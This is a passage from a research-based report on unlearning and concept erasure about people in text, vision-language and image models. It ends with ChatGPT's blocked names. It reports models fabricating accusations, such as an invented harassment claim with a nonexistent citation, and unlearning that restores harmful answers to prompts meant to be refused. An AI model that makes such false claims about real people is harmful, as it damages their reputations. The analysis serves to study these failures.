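| Instruction to behave as if it never knew the target | 12.8 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Training to refuse | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Training on invented biographies | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |

The method in the last row is closest to a substitute. The model made up descriptions of the target, and the team trained it to prefer them to the real ones. This hid the target exactly as well as gradient ascent did, but it lowered the neighbours' score by 35.5 points, compared with 11.7 for gradient ascent, and halved the score on general trivia. On a smaller model, Phi-3, invented biographies also damaged knowledge of the neighbours more than NPO did, while hiding slightly less about the target. Ye and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 with 200 public figures.

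The source of the forget set also affects the neighbours' score. When Jin's team applied gradient ascent to the target's Wikipedia page instead of the texts the model had written, the score was 68.1 rather than 79.0, with almost the same amount of forgetting. The team attributes the difference to the large amount of material on a Wikipedia page that is irrelevant to the target. Some of that material will be about other people, and gradient ascent suppresses it too.

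Refusal training lowered the score on ordinary questions about neighbours from 85.3 to 45.6, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model apparently retained most of these facts but declined questions too often. Refusal training was also the most stable method when Jin's team removed up to 50 people at once. Gradient ascent began to wreck the model at 30 people, a small number for a company that receives removal requests every day.

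### Mark Zuckerberg instead of Mark Cuban

Jin and colleagues print sample answers for seven targets, and for five of them the model altered by NPO brought in another real person with a similar name. It named Mark Zuckerberg in answers about the investor Mark Cuban, and gave Warren Buffett's nickname and birthday to US president Warren Harding. It attributed Alanis Morissette's song "You Oughta Know" to Alan Parsons. Asked which school Taylor Swift had attended in Wyomissing, it answered that Taylor Lautner, "not Taylor Swift", had gone there. It identified Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter as Paris Bennett, a contestant on *American Idol*.

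This likely happens because a model that has already written "Taylor" and can no longer continue with "Swift" will tend towards the next most probable surname. This would also explain why a model in the name-swap study confused Benedetto Varchi with Pope Benedict. If so, the people at risk include strangers who share the target's first name and are better known to the model, as well as people connected with the target. The team chose the samples for illustration, so five out of seven is not an error rate. Still, the original model answered correctly in every sample that includes its answer.

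The scoring handles such answers badly. The answer about Lautner gets full marks for recall because it contains the full name of the correct school, as if the model had remembered the fact about Swift. The answer about Paris Bennett also gets full marks, because it contains "Paris" and later "Hilton". An answer that names another person can therefore count as a failure to forget, and the score does not record that it is a false statement about that person.

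### Lost knowledge and false statements

A model that stops giving a true answer may give a false one instead, or no answer. A test that measures only accuracy does not distinguish between the two, and the samples include both. The singer Zayn Malik is one of Taylor Swift's neighbours in the test. After refusal training for Swift, the model answered that it did not know the title of Malik's first solo album. Broadcast.com, which Yahoo bought for $5.7 billion, is one of Mark Cuban's neighbours. After gradient ascent, the model gave the price as $4.4 billion, and after NPO, it answered that EarthLink, not Yahoo, had bought the company.

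All these answers lower the neighbour score, but they would affect a third party very differently. If a model loses the fact that A's sister C is a surgeon, its answers about C are less useful. If it replaces that fact with a false one, C has a false claim to correct. A's accountant B, who reported the fraud, may even be relieved if the model refuses to discuss the case, but an answer naming B as the culprit could end B's career.

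NPO lowered the neighbours' score by 18 points, so at most about 18% of the tested answers can have changed from true to false. The share would be zero if every lost answer were a refusal. Jin's team observed that gradient ascent, NPO and invented biographies tend to produce wrong answers, while instructions and refusal training tend to produce refusals, so a good part of NPO's 18-point drop is probably due to false statements. The upper limit applies only to these questions. A model can also answer correctly and then add something untrue about another person, which would not lower the score. The scores also don't measure how often the wrong answers named a person or accused one.

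### Why facts of the same kind suffer together

Following Wikipedia links may not even turn up the facts most at risk. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* examines how a small model unlearns the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The model could, for example, lose the connection between France and Paris, or it could lose some of its knowledge of what "capital" means, which would affect what it knows about every other country's capital.

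The mechanism follows from how training changes a matrix of weights. The input to the matrix is a list of numbers called the activation, $a$. Training also computes a gradient $g$, which indicates how the matrix's output should change. For a single token, the change to the weights is their product:

$$\Delta W = g\,a^{\top}$$

Two facts disturb each other to the extent that their changes point in the same direction, which the paper measures by the cosine, as GradSim does. Because each change is a product, the cosine is a product as well:

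$$\cos(\Delta W_1,\Delta W_2)=\cos(a_1,a_2)\cdot\cos(g_1,g_2)$$

In the experiment, the changes for unlearning the French fact and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine of about 0.84, so unlearning Paris pushed against Madrid 84% as strongly as against Paris itself. Two facts would have this cosine if, for example, their activations had a cosine of 0.95 and their gradients 0.88. The push was 37% and 19% as strong for Solitude and Edoras, the capitals of two fictional realms, and between 4% and 12% as strong for the nationalities of Napoleon and Mozart. False statements about capitals were not disturbed.

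The fact about Madrid is at risk because it has the same form as the fact about France, regardless of any connection between the two countries. If this carries over to people, unlearning "A was convicted of fraud" would disturb what the model has learned about the convictions and acquittals of people who never met A. A test built from the links on A's Wikipedia page would miss most of these people. A developer could easily add some by asking the model the same question about a few dozen people with no connection to A.

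However, the 84% comes from comparing changes to weights, not from counting wrong answers. Qin and colleagues made a similar comparison for knowledge edits and found that it did not predict which neighbouring answers would go wrong. After a large weight change, a model can still be right about a fact it has learned very firmly, such as the capital of Spain, but it would probably be wrong about a private person's acquittal that was mentioned in two news reports.

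The proposed remedy is to subtract the directions that many activations share before computing the change to the model, so that only what is specific to the target remains. The paper removes the average activation and the 24 most common activation directions, along with the average gradient and the 36 most common gradient directions. In tests of unlearning dangerous facts about biology and hacking, the loss on ordinary text rose by no more than 0.1%. This is promising, but the paper did not use the remedy to unlearn facts about people, and if a model began to say something false about a person, the loss on ordinary text would barely change.

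### Knowledge holes

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for questions on which an altered model fails, rather than relying on fixed tests. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the altered model answers badly, and whose answer is not in the forget set. They need the last condition because the model is supposed to fail on the forgotten material.

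They searched in two ways. Near the forget set, they took keywords from the texts to be forgotten and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a text explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. To search further away, they trained a second model to write questions by trial and error, with a higher reward the worse the altered model's answer was. A language model graded all answers from 1 to 10, and a grade of 1 usually meant an unfinished or unintelligible answer. The table gives the share of answers with that grade after unlearning, and the score on MMLU, a standard knowledge test:

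| Method | Near the forget set | Found by the search | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a limit on drift | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

The original models gave such answers to none of the nearby questions and to at most 1% of the others. The 98.7% figure comes from 75 questions that the team collected because the altered model failed on them, so it shows that these failures exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are. The nearby questions are better evidence because the team wrote them without consulting the altered model. Between a third and three quarters of the answers to those questions failed, while MMLU scores hardly changed.

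Ko and colleagues removed texts about drugs, weapons and dangerous biology, not texts about people. Most of the collapsed answers were also gibberish, which showed a loss of knowledge but contained no accusations against anyone.

Their attempts at repair are more worrying for third parties. Retraining one altered model on the holes they had found restored normal answers to nearby questions. But with the more effective of two versions of this retraining, the model again gave harmful answers to 90% of the prompts it was supposed to refuse, and a new search found questions on which 15% of answers collapsed. When they instead added the holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the share of collapsed answers near the forget set went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2% and 27.6% in successive rounds. A developer who repairs a model after a complaint from C may therefore bring back what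 A wanted removed, or move the damage to someone who has not complained.

You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the same problem in models that read images. They made models unlearn answers to unsafe questions about pictures, then put harmless phrases from those answers, such as "fill A with B", into requests about subjects like cooking and gardening. After unlearning with RMU, the average grade on these requests fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, although scores on two of three standard image tests hardly changed. As with the capitals, the damage depended more on the form of the text than on its subject. Their method kept the grade at 7.07 on that model, but it failed on a smaller one, where the success rate of unsafe requests rose from 17% to 80%.

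### Following the links between facts

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built their test from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. After removing a fact, such as Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize, they ask about it directly, in other words, in reverse and through up to three linked facts. "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" is one such question. Here are results for Llama 3, where 1 in the first three columns means that nothing of the right answer remained:

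| Method | Direct | Reverse | Linked | Other facts kept | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Instruction to forget | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

NEDS is the team's own method. It applies NPO to the target fact and at the same time trains the model to keep its answers on ten closely related facts:

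$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}+\lambda\sum_{n} w_n\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\right]$$

Here $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the question and answer for a related fact, $w_n$ is that fact's weight in the sum, and $\lambda$ sets how much the related facts count overall.

NEDS hid the direct answer completely, and the last column of the table shows no refusals, so the model must have said something else every time. The software that counted refusals looked for standard wording, though, and may have missed a few. Dahal's team did not report what the other answers said. They may have been vague or incoherent, but some were probably false, and a false answer to a reverse question gives the wrong name.

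Two further features limit what the test can show about third parties. The "other facts kept" are deliberately chosen so that their objects are more than three links from the forgotten fact's object, so a high score doesn't show that the model kept what it knew about A's co-defendants. The test also counts a failure on a linked question as successful forgetting. If a model has unlearned who directed a film and then cannot name the country of the film's director, it may have lost the connection to the director, as intended, or it may have lost the director's nationality, which is damage to a person outside the request.

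Dahal and colleagues also tested NEDS on RWKU. They report that it forgets more thoroughly than earlier methods and is competitive at retaining other knowledge. They acknowledge that NEDS prioritises forgetting over preserving neighbouring facts when the target and the facts to be kept are not clearly separate. In a fraud trial with several defendants, they often won't be. Dahal and colleagues expect the method to work for little-known people too, because even an obscure person has an employer and a home town. But the method can't protect anyone until somebody enters those facts into the graph.

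### Whether the truth comes back

Some people want a model to stop repeating a falsehood about them and go back to the truth, rather than forget them. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning can do this. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of them, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each falsehood appeared about 60 times. Training Llama 3 on a version of these passages mixed with unrelated true facts lowered its accuracy on the 1,051 facts from 66% to 46%. The team then tried to make the model unlearn these passages.

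For facts that the training had turned from right to wrong, there were three possible outcomes:

| Method | Truth restored | New wrong answer | Falsehood unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| Maximising the difference from the corrupted model | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

All three methods removed most of the falsehoods, so a developer who checked only for the original claims would be satisfied with any of them. But gradient ascent replaced about three quarters of the false answers it removed with other false answers. If a model wrongly states that B was convicted of fraud, B gains little if it says theft instead. Gradient ascent also made wrong 32% of the answers that had stayed correct despite the false passages, compared with 4% for NPO.

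Both methods made the planted answer less likely, but their results differed because NPO returned the probability to the original answer, while gradient ascent spread it over other plausible ones. When the unlearned passages contained only the false facts, accuracy after gradient ascent was 48% instead of 35%, still far below the original 66%.

NPO can restore the truth only if the model had already learned it. Rezaei and colleagues found that it did well at recovering citizenship and languages, which the original model mostly had right, but poorly at recovering causes of death and awards. A private person's true biography may never have been in the training data, in which case there is nothing to restore. The experiment was also easier than a real case because the developer had every false passage and the model had been trained on them last. As with the capitals, accuracy dropped on facts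 of the same type, even for people the false passages did not mention.

In a final test, the team replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five targets, so that every "John" became Nelson Mandela. After training on these passages, the model's accuracy on the five people fell from 67% to 31%. The best of the three methods raised it only to 32%. The test resembles the name swap by Sun and colleagues. B would suffer the same damage if a developer replaced A's name with B's throughout a set of documents and trained the model on them. If B complained, unlearning those documents would probably not restore the model's accuracy about B.

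## Erasing faces and artists from image models

If a developer removes person A from a model that reads images, the model may give the name of another person, B, when a user asks who is in a photograph of A. An image generator altered to remove A may produce a recognisable picture of B when a user requests a picture of A. Researchers have measured the first error directly, but tests of image generators mostly record only whether A still appears. All the evidence in this section comes from models that researchers altered in experiments.

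### Naming the wrong person in a photograph

A vision-language model is a language model with a vision encoder, a component that turns images into numbers the language model can process along with text. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, removed knowledge of certain people from two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL with three billion weights and Qwen3-VL with four billion. They counted an answer as an error only if it confidently gave exactly one name and that name was not the target's. Answers such as "I don't know", "a man" or "it might be A or B" did not count. The target's own name did not count either, because it is a failure to forget but names nobody else. A third model, Qwen3-8B, applied these rules to the answers.

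Unlike the tests on text models, this measures misidentification directly. The rule is lenient, though, because it counts "this might be B" as harmless.

The photographs came from VGGFace2, a public collection covering more than 9,000 people. Jia's team chose ten people whom Qwen2.5-VL already recognised in more than 400 photographs each. They used 500 photographs of each person, a fifth of them for testing. The aim was to make the models forget the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne while still recognising Alex Salmond, Alexis Tsipras, Arsène Wenger, Benedict Cumberbatch, François Fillon, Shinzō Abe and Viktor Orbán. All ten are famous men, so the results may not hold for women or for people with few photographs online.

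In the table, "wrong name" is the share of the 300 test photographs of forgotten people that received somebody else's name. "Kept" is the share of the 700 photographs of the other seven men that received the right name. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Wrong name, Qwen2.5-VL | Kept, Qwen2.5-VL | Wrong name, Qwen3-VL | Kept, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 3.7 | 80.6 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
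| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept people | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 99.0 | 52.3 |
| RMU | 0.7 | 46.1 | 62.3 | 68.0 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 100.0 | 4.6 | 100.0 | 30.3 |
| UNDIAL (imitates the model's own adjusted scores) | 1.0 | 8.4 | 81.3 | 62.9 |
| SAUCE (suppresses selected internal features) | 20.7 | 70.6 | 97.3 | 30.4 |
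| SLUG (changes a single layer) | 4.7 | 22.3 | 78.7 | 48.7 |
| HFRU (the team's own method) | 1.3 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 99.9 |

The zeros for gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-VL do not indicate success, because the altered model also failed to name any of the seven men it should still have recognized. SimNPO, by contrast, gave a wrong name for every photograph of a forgotten person on both models, yet this counts as successful forgetting because the target's name appeared in at most 5% of the answers. The probability removed from the target's name evidently went to other names, as in the fraud example.

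Qwen3-VL gave a wrong name for two thirds of the photographs before any unlearning, so only the increase above that rate can be due to unlearning. NPO raised the rate by 33 percentage points, while RMU did not raise it.

NPO's figures on this model also overlap. The target's name appeared in 8% of the answers, but the judge found that 99% named only somebody else. The software counted a surname alone, such as "Ferguson" or "Christie", as the target's name, so either some answers named a different person with the same surname or the judge made mistakes.

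### Other people's names, and then "sorry"

HFRU trains in two stages, and the first teaches the model to misidentify people. To break the link between each face and the right name, Jia's team relabelled photographs of the three men to be forgotten with names from the retain set, so a photograph of Ferguson might be labelled Wenger. On Qwen2.5-VL they changed only the vision encoder, because training the language part tends to teach a model to avoid a word while it still recognises the face. After this stage, the model gave a wrong name for 86.7% of the photographs.

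The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes five answers for each photograph, and software scores each answer $y$ about a forgotten person:

$$R(y) = -0.6\,n(y) + 0.5\,s(y)$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of times the forgotten name appears, and $s(y)$ is 1 if the answer contains a rewarded word and 0 otherwise. In a parallel experiment on pictures of dogs and elephants, the rewarded word was the broader category "animal". The equivalent for a face would be "a person", but Jia's team rewarded "sorry", as in an apology for being unable to identify somebody. The results for faces are therefore evidence about refusals rather than vaguer descriptions.

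Training then compares each score $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. Suppose four answers name Wenger and one apologises. The scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, so $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The apology gets +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. Without the reward for "sorry", all five answers would score zero, and training would not favour the apology.

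This matches what happened when Jia's team removed that reward. Qwen2.5-VL then gave a wrong name for 99.7% of the photographs, compared with 1.3% under the full method. The forgetting score on the same question was 99.67% in both cases, so a developer looking only at that score could not tell the two models apart.

Jia and colleagues also prove a lemma that the reward lowers the rate of false naming. It starts from a standard result about this kind of training, which gives the ideal outcome as

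$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the second stage, $\beta$ sets how closely training holds the model to it, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A reward for "sorry" leaves the top of the fraction unchanged for an answer that only gives a wrong name. It makes $Z$ larger, because the apologies now contribute more, and so every wrong-name answer becomes less likely.

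The formula also gives the size of the drop. If a share $q$ of the answers would contain "sorry" without the reward, a reward of $\lambda$ divides the rate of wrong names by $1-q+q\,e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With $q$ at 0.1 and $\lambda/\beta$ at 2, the divisor is about 1.64, which would cut a rate of 60% to 37%. Jia's team set $\lambda/\beta$ to 50, at which wrong names should almost disappear even if apologies were very rare at first.

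The proof assumes that the model sometimes apologises before the second stage, that training reaches the ideal outcome, and that an answer with a wrong name never contains the rewarded word. The last assumption failed for Qwen3-VL. In one sample, it identified a man as Jean-Marc Ayrault, a former French prime minister who was not among the ten people in the experiment, then withdrew the name and said sorry. That answer earns the reward despite giving the man a wrong name. With the second stage alone, 58.3% of the photographs received a wrong name.

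For Qwen3-VL, Jia's team solved this by adding explicit refusals to the first stage and training the language part as well, which brought the rate down to 1%. Some kind of first stage does seem necessary. When Qwen2.5-VL went through only the second stage, it gave no wrong names, but it still answered "yes" about half the time when asked whether a photograph showed the forgotten person. A first stage made up entirely of refusals might work as well without training the model on false identifications that use real people's names, but the team does not report one.

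### Describing the picture instead of the person

A model usually describes the picture when it does not recognise a face. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) observed this in LLaVA 1.6 in *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models*. The model's answers averaged 4.04 proper nouns and 0.68 colour words when it named the person, and 0.05 proper nouns and 2.72 colour words when it did not.

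Kim's team used such descriptions as the substitute. They prompted the original model to describe only what was visible, as if seeing the person for the first time. They then trained the model to give these descriptions for the people it was meant to forget, and used gradient ascent to make the biographical answers less likely. Training on descriptions alone left the biography in place, and gradient ascent alone reduced the model to repeating a word.

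One method in the comparison trains the model to answer with a randomly chosen text about someone in the retain set. Shown a photograph of Rihanna, this model identified her as Donald Trump and described his presidency. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst, the method scored 5.0 for fabrication in every test, compared with 1.0 to 1.8 for the descriptions.

The same method had a perfect success rate at unlearning. For an answer $o_i$ about person $i$, Kim's team measured the overlap $T$ with that person's Wikipedia summary $s_i$ and with other people's summaries $s_j$, and counted a success if

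$$\max_{j\neq i} T(o_i,s_j) \ge T(o_i,s_i)$$

An answer copied from Trump's biography passes this test easily because it resembles Trump's summary more than Rihanna's, so complete misidentification is one of the surest ways to pass. Kim and colleagues caught the problem only because they scored fabrication separately. Their experiment was small, covering at most 20 forgotten people out of the 25 the models recognised.

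Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) present a newer benchmark in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* They invented 60 people, gave each 24 images and a set of personal records, and tested whether altered models could still find a person through a face, a fingerprint, a document or a relative. Their software checks only whether the right answer appears in the response, so it counts a fabricated answer, such as the wrong person's name, as forgetting.

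One of their results suggests that the altered models may still make false matches. In the benchmark, a model is given two images of the same person and must answer whether they belong together, so the right answer is always "yes". On the two-billion-weight Qwen3-VL, one method raised the share of "yes" answers from 42.5% to 92.5% for forgotten people and from 34% to 74% for everyone else. The team notes that the test is unbalanced because it includes no pairs of different people. If the altered model had just become more likely to answer "yes", it would also match one person's photograph to another's medical record. Name swapping also made a text model more likely to answer "yes".

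### Steering an image generator towards a substitute

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, predicting the noise from the current image and the user's prompt. Concept erasure changes the prediction for one prompt. The developer picks a substitute, and the altered model learns to predict for the erased concept $c_e$ what the original model predicted for the substitute $c_s$:

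$$\left\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_s)\right\rVert^2+\left\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original model's noise prediction and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the altered model's. The second term keeps the altered model's predictions for a neutral prompt $c_n$ close to the original's. In the simplest versions, $c_s$ is an empty prompt or something like "a photo". If $c_s$ were another singer's name, the same formula would train the model to draw that singer when asked for the erased one.

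Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how the choice of substitute (the "target" in the title) affects the model's ability to draw other things. They chose 25 objects in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles, erased one object at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and generated 500 pictures of each object. They then used a standard image classifier to check whether each picture showed the intended object.

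When the substitute was an empty prompt, erasing an object mainly damaged the model's images of similar objects. Erasing the English springer spaniel made the model much worse at other spaniels and setters, but hardly affected vehicles or buildings. Erasing one object could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure for church bells, which got worse whatever the team erased. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time. If the same pattern holds for people, unrelated removals may damage a model's images of those whose faces it has barely learned.

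Bui's team also erased Taylor Swift and Van Gogh, which left the 25 tested objects largely unharmed. None of those objects is a person or a painting style, so the result doesn't show that other singers and painters are unaffected. If the damage is limited to similar concepts, it would fall on people who resemble Swift.

They then compared seven substitutes for the same object. A synonym, such as "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck", did the least damage but left the object in place. Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best choice in all five groups was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as a moving van for a garbage truck or a Clumber spaniel for an English springer. The spaniel preserved the other objects better than the broader category "dog" did.

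This advice would be dangerous for erasing people. The closest match for a singer is another singer of similar age and appearance, and the developer would choose that person because the model draws the two alike. The substitute that best protects the model's images of everyone else could make every request for the erased singer produce the other singer's face. Bui and colleagues did not compare substitutes for people, so it is unknown how often the other singer would be recognisable.

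Their own method searches for a substitute automatically and can blend several concepts. When they erased five of ten everyday objects at once, the classifier still recognized the other five in 95.6% of pictures meant to show them, compared with 79.9% for the next best method and 97.6% before erasure. For "nudity", the search went through substitutes such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". If the candidates included people's names, a search for a singer's substitute might well choose a real person.

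### Similar artists and misplaced attributes

Artists are a harder test of local damage than trucks, because many of them learned from one another. For *EraseBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased 15 artists one at a time and asked for pictures in the style of similar artists. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, served as the judge. These are the shares of pictures it assigned to the right artist:

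| Method | Erased artist (lower is better) | Similar artists (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% |

Receler removed the target artist most thoroughly but also did the most damage, cutting recognition of similar artists by two thirds. Erasing Degas visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. If this happened to a living illustrator, the model would produce something different under her name, although she had not asked for any change.

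Amara and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding similar concepts to the retain set reduced the damage, but the erased concept gradually came back as the set grew. Using "Post-Impressionism" as the substitute for Van Gogh did not reliably help. Participants in an 11-person study preferred the original model's pictures of concepts that had not been erased, which suggests that the losses are visible to people and not just an artifact of the automatic scores.

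Another side effect, closer to misattribution, is that an attribute requested for the erased object can appear on a different object. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) erased an object, then prompted for it alongside a second object, specifying a colour, size or material only for the erased one. After they erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The unaltered model put the attribute on the second object in about 35% of pictures, as measured by CLIP. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%, depending on the method.

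Saha and colleagues used 79 kinds of object but did not include people. If the effect extends to people, then after a developer erases A, a request for "A in handcuffs next to B" could produce a picture of B in handcuffs. This is an extrapolation from furniture and animals, but it would be easy to test. Such a picture would be worse for B than a blurred face.

### A hundred celebrities

The usual test for erasing faces comes from *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw well enough for GIPHY's Celebrity Detector, a face-recognition program, to identify. They erased up to 100 of them and tried to keep the other 100. With all 100 erased, the detector recognised the erased celebrities in 4.3% of their pictures, down from 96.5%. The erasure also made the celebrities they tried to keep less recognisable, with the detector identifying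 them in 84.6% of their pictures, down from 93.9%.

People who share a first name with someone whose face is being erased need special protection. MACE has to erase Bill Clinton but keep Bill Murray, and both prompts contain the word "Bill". Lu and colleagues observed that a diffusion model first forms a vague outline that could be anybody's face, and a specific identity appears only later. Changing the early steps therefore affects everyone called Bill, so MACE concentrates its training on the later steps, when Clinton's face takes shape. When the team trained evenly across all steps instead, the detector recognised only 61.8% of the pictures of celebrities meant to be kept.

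MACE also changes how the model processes the words around the name, because information about the name leaks into the rest of the prompt and can be enough to bring the face back. It trains a small separate add-on for each person and then merges the add-ons. How they are merged matters a good deal for third parties, since a version that averaged the add-ons, and also lacked the focus on later steps, kept only 32.2% of the other celebrities recognisable.

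Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, explain why long lists are difficult for faster methods that calculate the change to the weights directly instead of training. These methods balance the error from erased concepts that have not reached their substitutes against the error from kept concepts that have moved. Some error always remains in the kept concepts, and it accumulates as more people are erased.

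SPEED instead allows only changes that leave every concept in the retain set exactly where it was, much as AlphaEdit does for facts in text models. The room for such changes is

$$\dim = d_0-\operatorname{rank}(C_0C_0^{\top})$$

where $d_0$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents a concept and $C_0$ contains the lists for all kept concepts. Each additional person on the retain set usually uses up one dimension. With too many people, no exact solution has enough room left to erase anyone, and the method has to fall back on approximations.

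SPEED therefore calculates how far the erasure alone would move each concept on the developer's list of concepts to preserve, and drops those that would move less than average. This lets it erase 100 celebrities in five seconds, but the exact guarantee covers only people whom the developer listed and the calculation selected. It usually doesn't cover a private person who looks like one of the celebrities, because the developer won't have listed them.

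### Who appears instead

None of these studies checks whether an erased face turns into another recognisable person. MACE counts a picture as a success when the detector no longer identifies the celebrity named in the prompt, so a request for Bill Clinton that produced a perfect likeness of another politician would improve the score. The two versions of ESD often avoided this problem by accident, because they stopped producing faces at all when Lu's team asked for an erased celebrity. The check matters more for MACE, which is meant to produce a natural-looking picture, preferably of a broader category.

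The check would have taken little extra work. The detector identifies faces by name, so the team could have counted how often each name came up for the erased celebrities and looked for any that were unusually frequent. A celebrity detector would still miss a likeness to a private person.

They also don't check whether an erased style turns into another living artist's, which would be harder to establish. In MACE's test on 100 erased and 100 kept artists, the average CLIP score for the kept artists barely changed, from 28.9 to 28.6. That looks better than the result in *EraseBench*, probably in part because Amara's team deliberately chose similar artists. But CLIP compared each picture with its own prompt, so a low score for an erased artist doesn't show whose style replaced theirs.

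Bui and colleagues used the same kind of score to erase five names that people often put into image prompts, including the living artists Kelly McKernan and Tyler Edlin. One of the five, Ajin: Demi-Human, is a manga series, not an artist. They acknowledged that no reliable detector of artistic style exists, but they avoided human judges because they considered them slow, costly and easily biased. An artist who suspects that a model now imitates their work when users ask for a rival's would have to compare the pictures by eye.

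## Names blocked in ChatGPT and the people who share them

Without altering the model, a company can stop a chatbot from making statements about somebody by checking its output and cutting it off when a certain name appears. Users discovered in late November 2024 that OpenAI was doing this in ChatGPT with at least six names. The evidence here comes from a commercial product, and the false statements behind some of the blocks were ordinary model errors, not results of unlearning.

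### Six names that ended the chat

David Mayer was the first blocked name to attract attention. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that typing it anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the conversation, as did typing "Jonathan Turley" or "Jonathan Zittrain". Users soon found three more names, listed in Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).

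| Name | Person the reports connect with it | Known complaint to or about OpenAI | Status in early December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | False claim that he was guilty in a bribery case | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | False claim of sexual harassment | Blocked |
| Guido Scorza | Italian regulator | Asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT using his personal data | Blocked |
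| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None | Blocked |
| David Faber | CNBC news anchor | None reported | Blocked |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None reported | Released |

Hood is a real counterpart to B, the accountant who reported the fraud. He had worked at Note Printing Australia, part of the country's central bank, and ChatGPT listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case there. His lawyers said he had alerted the authorities and had never been charged (Fortune, 2023). Texts about the case presumably mention Hood and the bribes together, which was enough for an unaltered model to confuse the whistleblower with the culprits. Hood learned of the error from members of the public and threatened to sue. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had allowed.

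ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley. It placed the harassment on a trip that never took place, at a faculty where he had never taught, and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that people who looked him up in ChatGPT had been getting an error message for more than a year.

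Complaining did not reliably lead to a block. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name caused no error when Ars Technica tried it. Zittrain's name did cause an error, although he had never complained. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* presents the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats, an explanation that fits Hood much better than Zittrain.

### What OpenAI said, and what changed

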